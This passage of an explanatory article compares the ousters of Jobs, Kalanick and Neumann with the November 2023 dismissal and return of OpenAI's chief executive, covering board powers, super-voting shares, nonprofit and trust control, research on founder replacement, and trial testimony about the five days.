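# Classic technology founder ousters and leadership crises at frontier AI labs compared

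## Who can remove a chief executive

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive and co-founder. Ron Conway, a veteran Silicon Valley investor, posted that evening that it was "a Board coup" of a kind not seen since 1985, when Apple's directors pushed out Steve Jobs. *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) collected this and similar reactions the next day. The Bloomberg writer Ashlee Vance also compared the two events, but said the OpenAI dismissal was as if Apple had waited to remove Jobs until the iPhone was a triumph. Apple lost Jobs after two of its computers had sold badly.

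Conway's remark is hard to defend if taken literally. Travis Kalanick lost the top job at Uber in 2017, as did Adam Neumann at WeWork in 2019. *Ousted*, a paper by the law professors Aran and Pollman (2023) from the same month as Altman's dismissal, describes founders stepping down under pressure as a regular event in business. Investors applied much of the pressure at Uber and WeWork, so "coup" may still fit only Apple and OpenAI. The remark also implies that Apple's history is a guide to OpenAI's, which is a more interesting claim.

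In a founder ouster, a co-founder loses executive power through dismissal, demotion or a resignation under pressure. Frontier AI labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general AI models. How far the classic founder ousters explain leadership crises at these labs depends on whether the labs differ from the companies in the classic cases in the chief executive's shareholding, control by a nonprofit or trust, dependence on suppliers of computing power, employees' leverage and the reasons their boards give.

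### The ordinary chain of control

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. The rules below are Delaware's, because so many American companies incorporate there. Most are defaults that a company can change in its charter, its founding document.

Shareholders elect the directors at an annual meeting. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win the seats. The directors then run the company or supervise the people who do. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023, including Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. Under these rules, the other four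 could hold a meeting without them, and three votes at that meeting would be enough to carry a decision.

Under the default rules, a board doesn't need a good reason to dismiss a chief executive, and it doesn't have to give one. A commentary for founders on JD Supra, written after Altman's dismissal, describes boards as generally having "carte blanche" to hire and fire executives. It adds that OpenAI, a for-profit company under a nonprofit, is an imperfect analogy for most startups.

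Shareholders normally cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), a Delaware court struck down a bylaw, one of a company's internal rules, that gave shareholders this power. According to the law firm Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*, the court reasoned that the bylaw would stop directors from "discharging one of their most important functions". A company's charter can reserve the power for shareholders, but otherwise they have to change the board first. Holders of a majority of the votes can remove any or all directors, with or without cause. The main exception is a staggered board, which is divided into two or three groups of directors, with one group up for election each year. Shareholders can then remove directors only for cause, unless the charter allows removal without cause. If the board has three equal groups, a hostile majority needs two annual meetings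 to win control.

Directors and chief executives are fiduciaries, people who hold power for someone else's benefit, and they owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders. Broadly, they must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and must not put their own interests first (the duty of loyalty). According to the law firm Cooley (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider employees, customers or the public only so far as this also serves the shareholders' financial interests. Delaware courts rarely second-guess directors who were well informed and had no personal stake, so a chief executive who thinks the board made a foolish decision has little hope of a judge undoing it.

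### How founders protect themselves

A founder begins with all the shares and sells some at each round of fundraising, so the founder's share of the votes shrinks as the company grows. Aran and Pollman describe what founders and venture capitalists bargain over. Each side wants the right to name directors, and voting agreements bind shareholders to support the agreed nominees. Investors also ask for approval rights, which are contractual powers to block certain decisions without holding a board seat. Because venture capitalists invest in stages, they can also exert considerable pressure by declining to fund the next stage.

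Such contracts can give lenders direct power over whether a chief executive keeps the job. Cooley describes a rescue financing at MPower, which finances international students, in which two lenders obtained the right to name seven directors, a majority of the board, and a veto over the hiring and firing of management.

In the 1980s and 1990s, investors usually won this bargaining. Venture capitalists often controlled the board after a few funding rounds and brought in an experienced manager before the company went public. Fewer than half of the companies that went public still had a founder as chief executive. Jobs's departure from Apple in 1985 became the cautionary tale of the period, and Aran and Pollman say it led many later founders to negotiate for stronger protection. This complicates using Apple as a precedent for later companies.

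Their strongest weapon is the super-voting share, which carries several votes where an ordinary share carries one. Suppose the founder owns a fraction s of the equity, each founder share carries k votes, and nobody else holds such shares. The founder casts ks votes for every 1 − s votes that the other shareholders cast, so:

founder's share of the votes = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

A founder who owns 10% of the equity in shares with ten votes each, while all other shares carry one vote, has about 53% of the votes, enough to elect the whole board. With the ordinary one vote per share, the same stake carries 10% of the votes. If the founder's shares carry k votes each, the founder has a majority when they make up more than 1 / (k + 1) of the equity, which is about 9.1% at ten votes a share and about 4.8% at twenty. If new share issues dilute the founder with ten votes a share from 10% of the equity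 to 9%, the founder's voting share falls to 49.7% and the founder loses the majority.

Share structures that give founders extra votes, typically ten or even twenty per share, are common among American technology companies, according to Fortune (2026). Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, both have them. They were rare in 2004, the year Google went public, when companies with two classes of shares made up only 3% of stock-market flotations, according to figures that Aran and Pollman cite. By 2017–2019, companies with several classes of shares and a founder in control made up 19% of flotations.

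SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is an extreme recent case. It is relevant to AI because it acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Musk would have 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. The formula gives 88% for a founder with that stake. Musk's figure is lower because other insiders also hold the ten-vote Class B shares and some of his own shares are ordinary ones. A later filing, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), put his voting power after the flotation at about 82.4%.

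Musk's protection also goes beyond votes for the board. Only the Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, and he controls that class, so the directors cannot dismiss him. The Council of Institutional Investors objected to this provision in a letter to the company, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* quotes the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk calling it "not common", since boards usually keep the formal authority to dismiss a chief executive.

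The council, an association of pension funds and other large investors, says that shareholders' votes should match the money they have at risk. Where votes are unequal, it says the arrangement should lapse within seven years unless each class of shareholders agrees to extend it. Defenders of super-voting shares reply that founders need protection from short-term pressure if they are to carry out an unusual plan, and that nobody has to buy the shares. Aran and Pollman consider the evidence on economic results inconclusive.

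### Nonprofit boards, public benefit corporations and trusts

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Some nonprofits have members, who elect the board much as shareholders would. Others have no voting members apart from the directors, so the sitting directors choose their successors. A court or a state attorney general may intervene if these directors abandon the organisation's purpose, but investors, employees and the chief executive cannot vote to replace them.

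The directors' duty changes too, because they must serve the nonprofit's purpose. The purpose of the OpenAI nonprofit, which controlled the company that sold ChatGPT, was to ensure that highly capable AI benefits humanity. The technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote at the time that the directors had the power to fire Altman if they believed he was not serving that purpose, and that making money was not their responsibility. The collection *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023) reproduces the passage.

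A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is still a for-profit company, and its shareholders elect the directors in the usual way. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. Only shareholders, not the intended beneficiaries, can sue if the directors get the balance wrong. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

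PBC status does not change who votes, but it widens the reasons on which directors may act. In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery gave its first guidance on how this works in a sale of control, after shareholders of MPower, itself a PBC, challenged the rescue financing. The court held that PBC directors, unlike directors of ordinary corporations, do not have to seek the best price for shareholders in such a deal. Their decision stands if it is informed and disinterested and at least some people of sound judgment would approve it. The case did not involve a dismissal, but the statute applies the same test to any decision that requires PBC directors to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. A board that removed a chief executive for endangering the public benefit would therefore probably have the same protection.

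A trust can gain power over a company's board through the share structure. A Delaware charter may create a special class of shares whose holders elect one or more directors, and only those holders can remove those directors without cause. Trustees who hold this class can choose some or even most of the board while owning little or none of the company's value. The main example among the AI labs is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect directors but have no financial stake in the company.

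A trust may restrain a founder or help keep one in power, depending on who chooses the trustees and what the trustees must do. At Palantir, a data-analysis company, the founders hold a special class of shares through a trust that guarantees them at least 49.99% of the votes.

### Formal power and a removal that lasts

Having enough votes to remove a chief executive does not ensure that the removal will last. The company still has to find a successor, keep its staff, pay its bills and retain its suppliers, and the people it needs for this may want the old chief executive back.

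Formal power does not always decide whether a chief executive stays or goes. Founders who control the votes sometimes leave anyway. John Foley, a founder of the exercise-bike company Peloton, held nearly 40% of the votes through shares with twenty votes each, and two co-founders held another 18%. Together, the three could have replaced any board that opposed Foley. Yet after the share price plunged and an activist hedge fund campaigned for his removal, Foley stepped down as chief executive in February 2022 and gave up the chairmanship that September. Aran and Pollman list pressures that voting control does not prevent, including lack of cash, legal trouble and hostile employees. They also stress founders' personal debts. Many founders borrow against their shares, and when the price falls the lender can demand repayment or sell the shares.

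One study that Aran and Pollman cite found that 58% of companies with two classes of shares changed chief executive within five years of going public, compared with 62% of companies with one class, a difference that was not statistically significant. The figures cover chief executives in general and do not separate forced departures from voluntary ones, so they are limited evidence about ousters. They do suggest that super-voting shares don't guarantee that a chief executive will keep the job. A founder who keeps those shares can still use the votes to negotiate a lucrative exit, or to replace the board later and return.

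A board can also have the votes to remove a chief executive but fail to keep him out. Altman owned no shares in OpenAI and had no formal power to reverse his dismissal, but he was chief executive again within five days. Thompson thought Altman's lack of a financial stake had contributed to his dismissal. The columnist Dave Lee, in the same collection, judged from the weekend after the dismissal that the lack of a stake had made no difference, because a popular founder had been powerful enough to overturn the board's decision almost at once. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since Thompson was explaining how the board could dismiss Altman and Lee was explaining why the dismissal would not last.

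Boards of ordinary shareholder-owned companies, like those of nonprofits, can reverse themselves. Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, stepped down on 12 November 2026. Nvidia's chair then said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. Days later, on 23 November, Nvidia announced that the directors had voted unanimously to reinstate him.

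The table compares these two reversals with the three older cases. In the Apple case, Lichtenberg and Ivanova mistakenly call Jobs "co-CEO" in 1985, when John Sculley was the sole chief executive. Jobs was chairman and ran the Macintosh division, so he lost executive power rather than the top job.

| Company | Date | Who acted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1985 | The board, siding with Sculley | Jobs left the company and returned in 1997 |
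| Uber | June 2017 | A group of large investors | Kalanick resigned as chief executive and did not return to the post |
| WeWork | September 2019 | Investors and directors | Neumann resigned as chief executive and did not return to the post |
| OpenAI | 17 November 2023 | Four of the six directors | Altman returned within five days, under a new board |
| Nvidia | 12 November 2026 | Huang, stepping down under pressure | The board reinstated Huang on 23 November |

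## How founders lost power at Apple, Uber and WeWork

Jobs, Kalanick and Neumann had very different amounts of formal power when they were ousted. Jobs owned about 11% of Apple, Kalanick had 16% of the votes at Uber, and Neumann had a majority of the votes at WeWork.

### Apple, 1985

Michael Scott, an experienced manufacturing manager, became Apple's first chief executive in 1977, when both founders seemed too inexperienced for the job. Jobs later recruited John Sculley from Pepsi, and Sculley became president and chief executive in April 1983 (Computer History Museum, 2012). The arrangement was awkward because Jobs reported to Sculley as head of the Macintosh division but also chaired the board that supervised him.

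In *Behind the Fall of Steve Jobs*, Uttal (1985) reconstructed the story that summer from the accounts of anonymous insiders. Jobs was the largest shareholder, with 11.3%, and Mike Markkula, a director and former president of the company, had 9%. Jobs had no super-voting shares, so he could not overrule the board without considerable support from other shareholders.

Poor sales gave the directors a reason to act. The Macintosh division planned to sell 150,000 machines over Christmas 1984 and fell short by about 50,000. Sales averaged 19,000 a month in early 1985 and kept falling. Apple's quarterly profit fell from $46 million in the Christmas quarter to $10 million in the next. The division was also months late with equipment that business customers wanted, including a large disk drive.

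At a board meeting on 11 April, directors urged Sculley to assert himself. Sculley answered that it was hard to manage Jobs, who was both a division head and the chairman. The board decided that Jobs would give up the division but set no date. Sculley understood this as a gradual handover, while Jobs apparently took the delay as a reprieve.

In late May Jobs tried to have Sculley removed instead. He sounded out directors and senior executives, and one director told him the board supported Sculley. Sculley learned of the plan almost immediately and confronted Jobs in front of the executive committee on 24 May. Jobs then hosted a dinner for Markkula and the Macintosh managers, seemingly hoping to sway the board through Markkula. Markkula said little, except that a reorganisation was coming.

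On 31 May, Apple announced a new structure that divided the company by function instead of by product and gave Jobs no operating role. Del Yocam, who had run the more profitable Apple II division, took over engineering, manufacturing and distribution. Jean-Louis Gassée, the head of Apple France, took product development, and Bill Campbell took American sales and marketing. Apple therefore had managers ready to take over Jobs's work, and Sculley had already been chief executive for two years. The company also had about $190 million in cash and no long-term debt, so the board's support for Sculley was enough to remove Jobs from operations without anyone threatening Apple's funding.

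Jobs kept his shares, then worth about $120 million, and remained chairman. He stayed for another three and a half months after the board sided with Sculley, although Lichtenberg and Ivanova write that he quit immediately. In July Sculley told reporters that there was "no role for Steve Jobs in the running of this company" except as chairman, according to Technologizer's *Steve Jobs Steps Down the First Time* (2011).

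On 12 September Jobs told the board he was starting a new company and offered to resign. The directors asked him to wait a week and suggested that Apple might invest. Their attitude changed when they learned which Apple employees he was taking, as the Centre for Computing History's *Steve Jobs leaves Apple to start NeXT* recounts. He resigned on 17 September, and Apple sued him. In his resignation letter, reproduced in Mac History's *I am but 30 and want still to contribute and achieve*, Jobs complained that the reorganisation had left him with "no work to do and no access even to regular management reports".

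*Whither Apple?* (Robbeloth, 1985) reported that most people who followed the industry thought the change was good for Apple, or even crucial. Some employees loyal to Jobs talked of leaving, but according to Uttal even his strongest supporters considered the new structure an improvement. Sculley led Apple until 1993. Jobs returned in 1997, after Apple bought the company he had founded in the meantime.

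### Uber, 2017

At Uber, investors acted before the board did. On 20 June 2017, two venture capitalists took a letter to Kalanick's hotel in Chicago from the venture capital firms Benchmark, First Round, Menlo and Lowercase and the fund manager Fidelity. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reproduces the text. The five investors said they together held about 40% of the votes and 28% of the stock. Citing a series of scandals, they asked Kalanick to resign "immediately and permanently" and to support a search for a successor under an independent chairperson. They also wanted independent directors in two of the three board seats he controlled, and an experienced chief financial officer.

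Benchmark, which led the effort, owned 13% of Uber and controlled 20% of the votes, according to Fortune's *Travis Kalanick Calls Uber Investor's Lawsuit Against Him a 'Public and Personal Attack'* (2017). Kalanick had about 10% of the stock and 16% of the votes, according to Stanford Law School. Both had roughly one and a half times the votes they would have had under one share, one vote, and super-voting shares do little to protect a founder when the investors have them too.

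Still, 40% is not a majority. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that the investors would have needed the support of Garrett Camp, Uber's co-founder and chairman, and Ryan Graves, its first employee, to force Kalanick out. Kalanick could have refused the letter's demand and made the investors find the votes, but he resigned within a day.

In court papers that August, Kalanick said he had acted under duress. He said Benchmark threatened a public campaign against him, and that its partners handed him a draft resignation letter and gave him hours to sign it. His mother's funeral had been less than two weeks earlier. Fortune's *Uber Co-Founder Travis Kalanick Calls Benchmark Lawsuit a 'Fabrication'* (2017) summarises the filing. This is his side of a lawsuit, but the speed of his resignation is consistent with it.

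Kalanick kept his shares and a surprising amount of influence over the board. In June 2016 Uber had enlarged its board from eight voting directors to eleven and given him the sole right to fill the three new seats. When he resigned, he lost the seat reserved for the chief executive, so he appointed himself to one of the three, while the other two stayed empty. Benchmark sued him in Delaware on 10 August for fraud, breach of contract and breach of fiduciary duty, and asked the court to cancel the 2016 vote, which would have removed him from the board. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Benchmark alleged that Kalanick had hidden misconduct at Uber when he obtained the seats, and that he wanted to fill the board with allies and prepare his return as chief executive. Kalanick replied that Benchmark had known about the events behind the fraud claim.

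No court decided who was right. Uber had no successor ready in June, and it took until late August to choose Dara Khosrowshahi, the head of the travel company Expedia. Khosrowshahi then helped broker a settlement tied to an investment by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. In October all eleven directors, including two whom Kalanick had just appointed without warning, voted that every share would carry one vote once the SoftBank deal closed. According to BuzzFeed News' *Uber Searches For Harmony*, the change would cut Kalanick's share of the votes from 16% to 11%.

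In November, Fortune (2017) reported that Benchmark had suspended its lawsuit against Kalanick so that SoftBank's deal to buy Uber shares could go ahead. SoftBank bought about 15% of the company, mostly from existing shareholders. After the deal closed in January 2018, Benchmark dropped the suit on terms that barred it from suing again over the same issue, according to Business Insider's *Benchmark has dropped its lawsuit against Travis Kalanick*. Kalanick was selling almost a third of his stake for $1.4 billion, PYMNTS reported.

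Kalanick resigned within a day, but securing his departure took another seven months. Uber had no permanent chief executive for the first two months, and during that time Benchmark sued to prevent his return. Khosrowshahi then filled the vacancy. The SoftBank deal later reduced Kalanick's votes and let him and his opponents sell some of their shares.

### WeWork, 2019

Neumann could have dismissed the directors who wanted him gone. WeWork, which leases buildings and rents them out as shared offices, published a prospectus for its stock-market flotation in August 2019. The prospectus gave Neumann's shares twenty votes each, enough for a majority. Prospective investors disliked his voting power, the company's losses (about $1.9 billion in 2018, on revenue of $1.8 billion) and his private dealings with the company, such as leasing it buildings that he partly owned. In September WeWork cut his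 votes to ten a share, which left him with a majority. SoftBank had valued WeWork at $47 billion in January, but by mid-September WeWork's bankers were discussing figures as low as $10 billion. Despite the cut in Neumann's votes, WeWork postponed the flotation.

The delay was dangerous because WeWork was spending so fast. Banks had agreed to lend it $6 billion, but only if the flotation raised at least $3 billion, so without a flotation it would get neither. SoftBank was the largest outside investor and the most likely source of a rescue. Both SoftBank and several directors pressed for Neumann to go.

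On 24 September Neumann stepped down as chief executive and agreed to a further cut in the voting power of his shares, to three votes each. He lost his voting majority as a result. A founder who is the only holder of three-vote shares needs more than 25% of the equity to have a majority. Two senior WeWork executives, Artie Minson and Sebastian Gunningham, became joint chief executives the same day, and Neumann stayed on as non-executive chairman.

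By late October WeWork was within weeks of running out of cash. It accepted a rescue from SoftBank, and Neumann gave up the chairmanship. SoftBank agreed to arrange $5 billion in new loans, bring forward $1.5 billion it had already promised, and buy up to $3 billion of shares from existing holders. It expected to end up with about 80% of the equity.

News reports put Adam Neumann's exit package from WeWork at as much as $1.7 billion, which is a little misleading. Up to $970 million of it was for shares he could choose to sell to SoftBank. About $500 million was credit to repay bank loans secured by his shares. The $185 million consulting fee most resembled a payment for leaving. SoftBank withdrew from the share purchase in April 2020, Neumann sued, and under a settlement in February 2021 it bought fewer of his shares. He tried to buy WeWork out of bankruptcy in 2024 and failed.

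Nobody could have outvoted Neumann in September 2019, but his votes gave him little power without the money to keep WeWork open. His personal loans gave him another reason to make a deal. SoftBank could offer to solve both problems if he left.

### How often founders lose the job

These three cases are famous and may not be typical. Noam Wasserman, then a professor at Harvard Business School, examined 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008). Half of the founders were no longer chief executive when their companies were three years old. Only 40% still had the job in the fourth year, and fewer than 25% led their companies' initial public offerings. A sample of this size and period can't support conclusions about business founders generally, although magazine articles such as Forbes' *Founders Can't Scale* repeat the numbers as if it could.

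Wasserman also wrote that four out of five founders were forced to step down. This makes more sense as a share of those who left, since 40% of founders were still in office in the fourth year, so at most 60% could have been forced out by then.

Later figures for companies that went public are less drastic, but they also show that founders often leave the top job. Among start-ups that first raised venture capital between 1990 and 2012 and later went public, almost 60% no longer had a founder as chief executive when they did so. Of the founders who were still in charge, half were no longer running a public company three years later. Apple, Uber and WeWork are therefore unusually famous, but losing a founder from the top is common.

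### Whether replacing a founder helps

If replacing a founder usually improves a company, investors have little reason to reverse the decision. But the effect is hard to measure because investors often replace founders when a company is already in trouble. In a simple comparison, problems that came before the replacement would look like results of it.

Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, tried to get around this problem by using changes in American state law. They followed 11,929 venture-backed start-ups founded between 1995 and 2008, about 15% of which replaced at least one founder. The replaced founders included both chief executives and people in lower positions. Fourteen states changed how strictly their courts enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a competitor. Strict enforcement makes it harder to hire experienced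 executives from other companies. Ewens and Marx found that start-ups replaced fewer founders where enforcement became stricter, and more where it became looser.

The method compares the two consequences of a change in the law:

effect of replacing a founder = change in the success rate / change in the replacement rate

In an example with invented numbers, stricter enforcement lowers the share of start-ups that replace a founder by 5 percentage points and the share that succeed by 2 points. If the law affects success only through replacements, each replacement raises the chance of success by 2/5, or 40 percentage points.

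Ewens and Marx count a flotation or an attractive acquisition as success. In one version of their analysis, a plain comparison showed that companies that replaced a founder were about 6 percentage points less likely to succeed. When the same version used the legal changes as the source of variation in founder replacement, the estimated effect was a 42-point increase in the chance of success, with a range of uncertainty from about 11 to 73 points. The estimated value of the company when its investors cashed out was about five times as high, again with a very wide range. These figures come from the *Internet Appendix of "Founder Replacement and Startup Performance"* and do not adjust for lasting differences between states.

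Other versions of the estimate in the appendix are harder to believe. When Ewens and Marx compared start-ups within the same investor's portfolio, the estimated gain in the chance of success rose to 90 percentage points, and the estimated value of the company was about 277 times as high, which is too large to be the effect of a new executive. In this version, the legal changes predicted replacements only weakly. The estimate divides by the strength of that relationship, and dividing by a small, uncertain number can produce enormous results, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

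Even the direction depends on the assumption that non-compete law affects start-ups only by changing the supply of replacement executives. That is a strong assumption, because the same law affects whether a start-up can hire engineers and whether its own staff can leave for a competitor. Ewens and Marx checked whether stricter enforcement changed the total number of flotations and acquisitions in a state. They found no significant effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one. (Ewens is also an adviser to, and investor in, the firm that supplied the data.)

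Ewens and Marx measured what happens when companies replace founders because a suitable outsider is available. They found that replacement helped more when the founder left the company entirely than when the founder stayed in another role. This fits the trouble Apple had with a former division head as chairman, and Uber had with a former chief executive on the board.

Studies of founder control and replacement have produced mixed results. *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (Conti and Graham, 2016) found that well-connected investors made a change of chief executive more likely and that performance improved afterwards. *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2016) found that, among 6,130 American start-ups, those in which the founder still controlled the board or held the top job were worth significantly less. This is a correlation, and it may arise because founders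 of promising companies raise more money and so give up more control. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen and Thompson, 2015) found that, among 4,172 Danish start-ups, those that replaced the founder failed much more often but grew considerably faster if they survived.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from start-ups whose founders died. Becker and Hvide, in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied nearly 1,500 such deaths and found large, lasting damage to growth and profits. Among the larger start-ups, a founder's death reduced sales by about 60% on average. Becker and Hvide attribute the damage mainly to the loss of the founder's own special contribution rather than to the disruption of a handover. Wang (2019), in *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, also found that young British companies suffered when senior managers left, and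 took this as a sign that such managers are hard to replace.

These results can all be true. Founders die whether or not investors want to replace them, so Becker and Hvide measure what a typical founder is worth, while Ewens and Marx measure what happens when investors have found someone they prefer. Unexpectedly losing a valuable founder may do great harm even if most replacements that investors arrange do some good. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to large companies. The start-ups in Ewens and Marx's sample were on average less than four years old, and *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a 2026 US Census working paper, found that a founder's departure drives away more staff in older and larger start-ups.

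### When a removal lasts

The three cases suggest that a founder's removal lasts when the people who supply the company's money or votes support it and a successor is ready. At Apple, the board backed Sculley, who was already chief executive. At WeWork, SoftBank controlled the money, and two executives took over immediately. Uber is the most informative case because its investors had no successor in June 2017, and Kalanick remained a threat to them until they had a new chief executive and a deal that reduced his votes.

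Formal power to dismiss the founder matters less than financial backing or a successor. Apple's board had that power over Jobs, Uber's five investors lacked a majority, and Neumann could remove WeWork's directors, yet all three removals lasted. Because the founder stayed out each time, these cases can't show that a removal would fail without financial backing or a successor. Testing that requires a case in which a board dismissed a founder and then had to take the founder back.

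## The five days at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on a Friday and announced his return the following Tuesday night. Much of what is now known about the days in between comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company over its turn towards profit. Musk, a co-founder, had left OpenAI's board in 2018. A federal judge dismissed his claims after a jury sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. By then, most of the people involved in the five days had given depositions, which are sworn interviews before trial, and several had testified again in court in spring 2026.

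These witnesses had personal interests in the dispute. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, voted to dismiss Altman. He had left the company by the time of the trial but still owned a stake worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Two other directors who voted with him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their board seats and had reason to defend their decision. The text messages from that weekend are better evidence than anyone's memory two years later, although Musk's lawyers chose which of them to file.

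### Four votes out of six

OpenAI began 2023 with nine directors. Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, both technology investors, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left during the year. Three of the remaining six worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman. The other three were Toner, a researcher at a policy centre in Washington; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

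OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any director in writing, without a meeting or a warning. A board of eight or nine needed five signatures, but a board of six or seven needed only four. By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still needed Sutskever's signature, because the board would have split three to three if he had sided with Altman and Brockman.

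Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because removal was not feasible for most of that time. He said he was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures from the board brought that about.

His opportunity might not have lasted. Four votes would still have been a majority with one more director, but two more would have raised the requirement to five. The board had been trying to recruit for months. It considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups. In deposition extracts published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Toner testified that Altman stalled and contributed significantly to a deadlock. If that is right, Altman's resistance to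 new directors helped keep the board small enough for four people to dismiss him.

Toner also described attempts to remove sitting directors. In April 2023 Altman wrote to the board that D'Angelo had too large a conflict of interest because Quora sold Poe, a chatbot service that used models from OpenAI and its competitors. D'Angelo kept his seat after Toner objected that the directors had already agreed on a different test, which was whether a director was closely involved with a company that trained competing models.

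That October Toner co-published a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. She later said that Altman began lying to other directors to push her off the board, as Fortune (2024) reported. McCauley supported part of this account in her deposition, agreeing that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave. Sutskever also thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and testified that he had, at least at one point, supported asking Toner to go. Within weeks he was working with her to dismiss Altman. Toner's departure alone would not have saved Altman, because the other three directors who removed him would still have been a majority of a five-member board.

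### A decision made in secret

Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman, according to court notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Sutskever told the court that he had already discussed removing Altman "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati supplied most of the screenshots for the 52-page memo he then wrote for the three independent directors. Sutskever said the directors had asked for the memo, and that the request most likely came from D'Angelo.

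Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". This fear was reasonable if Altman was as manipulative as the memo alleged, but secrecy also made the allegations hard to check. The memo named colleagues who could confirm particular incidents, but Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to several of them and did not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. He had heard some of the memo's claims second-hand from Murati. When asked whether relying on such knowledge had been a mistake, he called it "an invitation for further investigation".

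On 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Murati that night, which gave her less than a day to prepare. She called Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. GeekWire reconstructed these timings from the court exhibits. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella testified that a director should have contacted him beforehand and that the handling was "amateur city".

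### Friday to Monday

At noon California time on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman he was fired. It published a short statement saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The four directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers resigned too.

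Sutskever had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way", but Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had pledged loyalty to Altman and Brockman and promised to resign. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her account of the calls is second-hand, and the employees may not have needed much encouragement to be loyal.

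By Saturday the two sides were discussing Altman's return. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without him, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and said he disagreed. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported soon afterwards that Toner said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with what she considered an intimidation tactic.

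Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. Murati, still interim chief executive, seems to have used the position to rehire Altman. Altman asked her by text whether D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, and she said yes. The directors then looked for someone to replace her. Two technology executives reportedly declined the job before Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, accepted it and became OpenAI's second interim chief executive in three days.

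The board also issued a statement on Sunday that it "firmly stands by its decision". Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name on a statement, apparently this one. Overnight she and Altman exchanged dozens of messages. When he asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Directionally very bad." She told him the directors were convinced of their decision and "don't care if everyone quits". Altman found this hard to reconcile with the directors having told him "all weekend they wanted me back".

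Nadella announced that night that Microsoft would hire Altman and his colleagues. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman there unless the board resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and later said he had withdrawn his support for the dismissal "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed."

After Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had three of the board's four votes, because Altman and Brockman were no longer directors. They could lawfully have kept Shear as CEO, but hardly anyone at OpenAI was willing to work for him.

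### The call with Anthropic

During the weekend the board also talked to Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI employees, about a merger. This might have resolved the board's difficulty by giving OpenAI new leaders from Anthropic. Witnesses agree that a call took place but dispute nearly all the other details.

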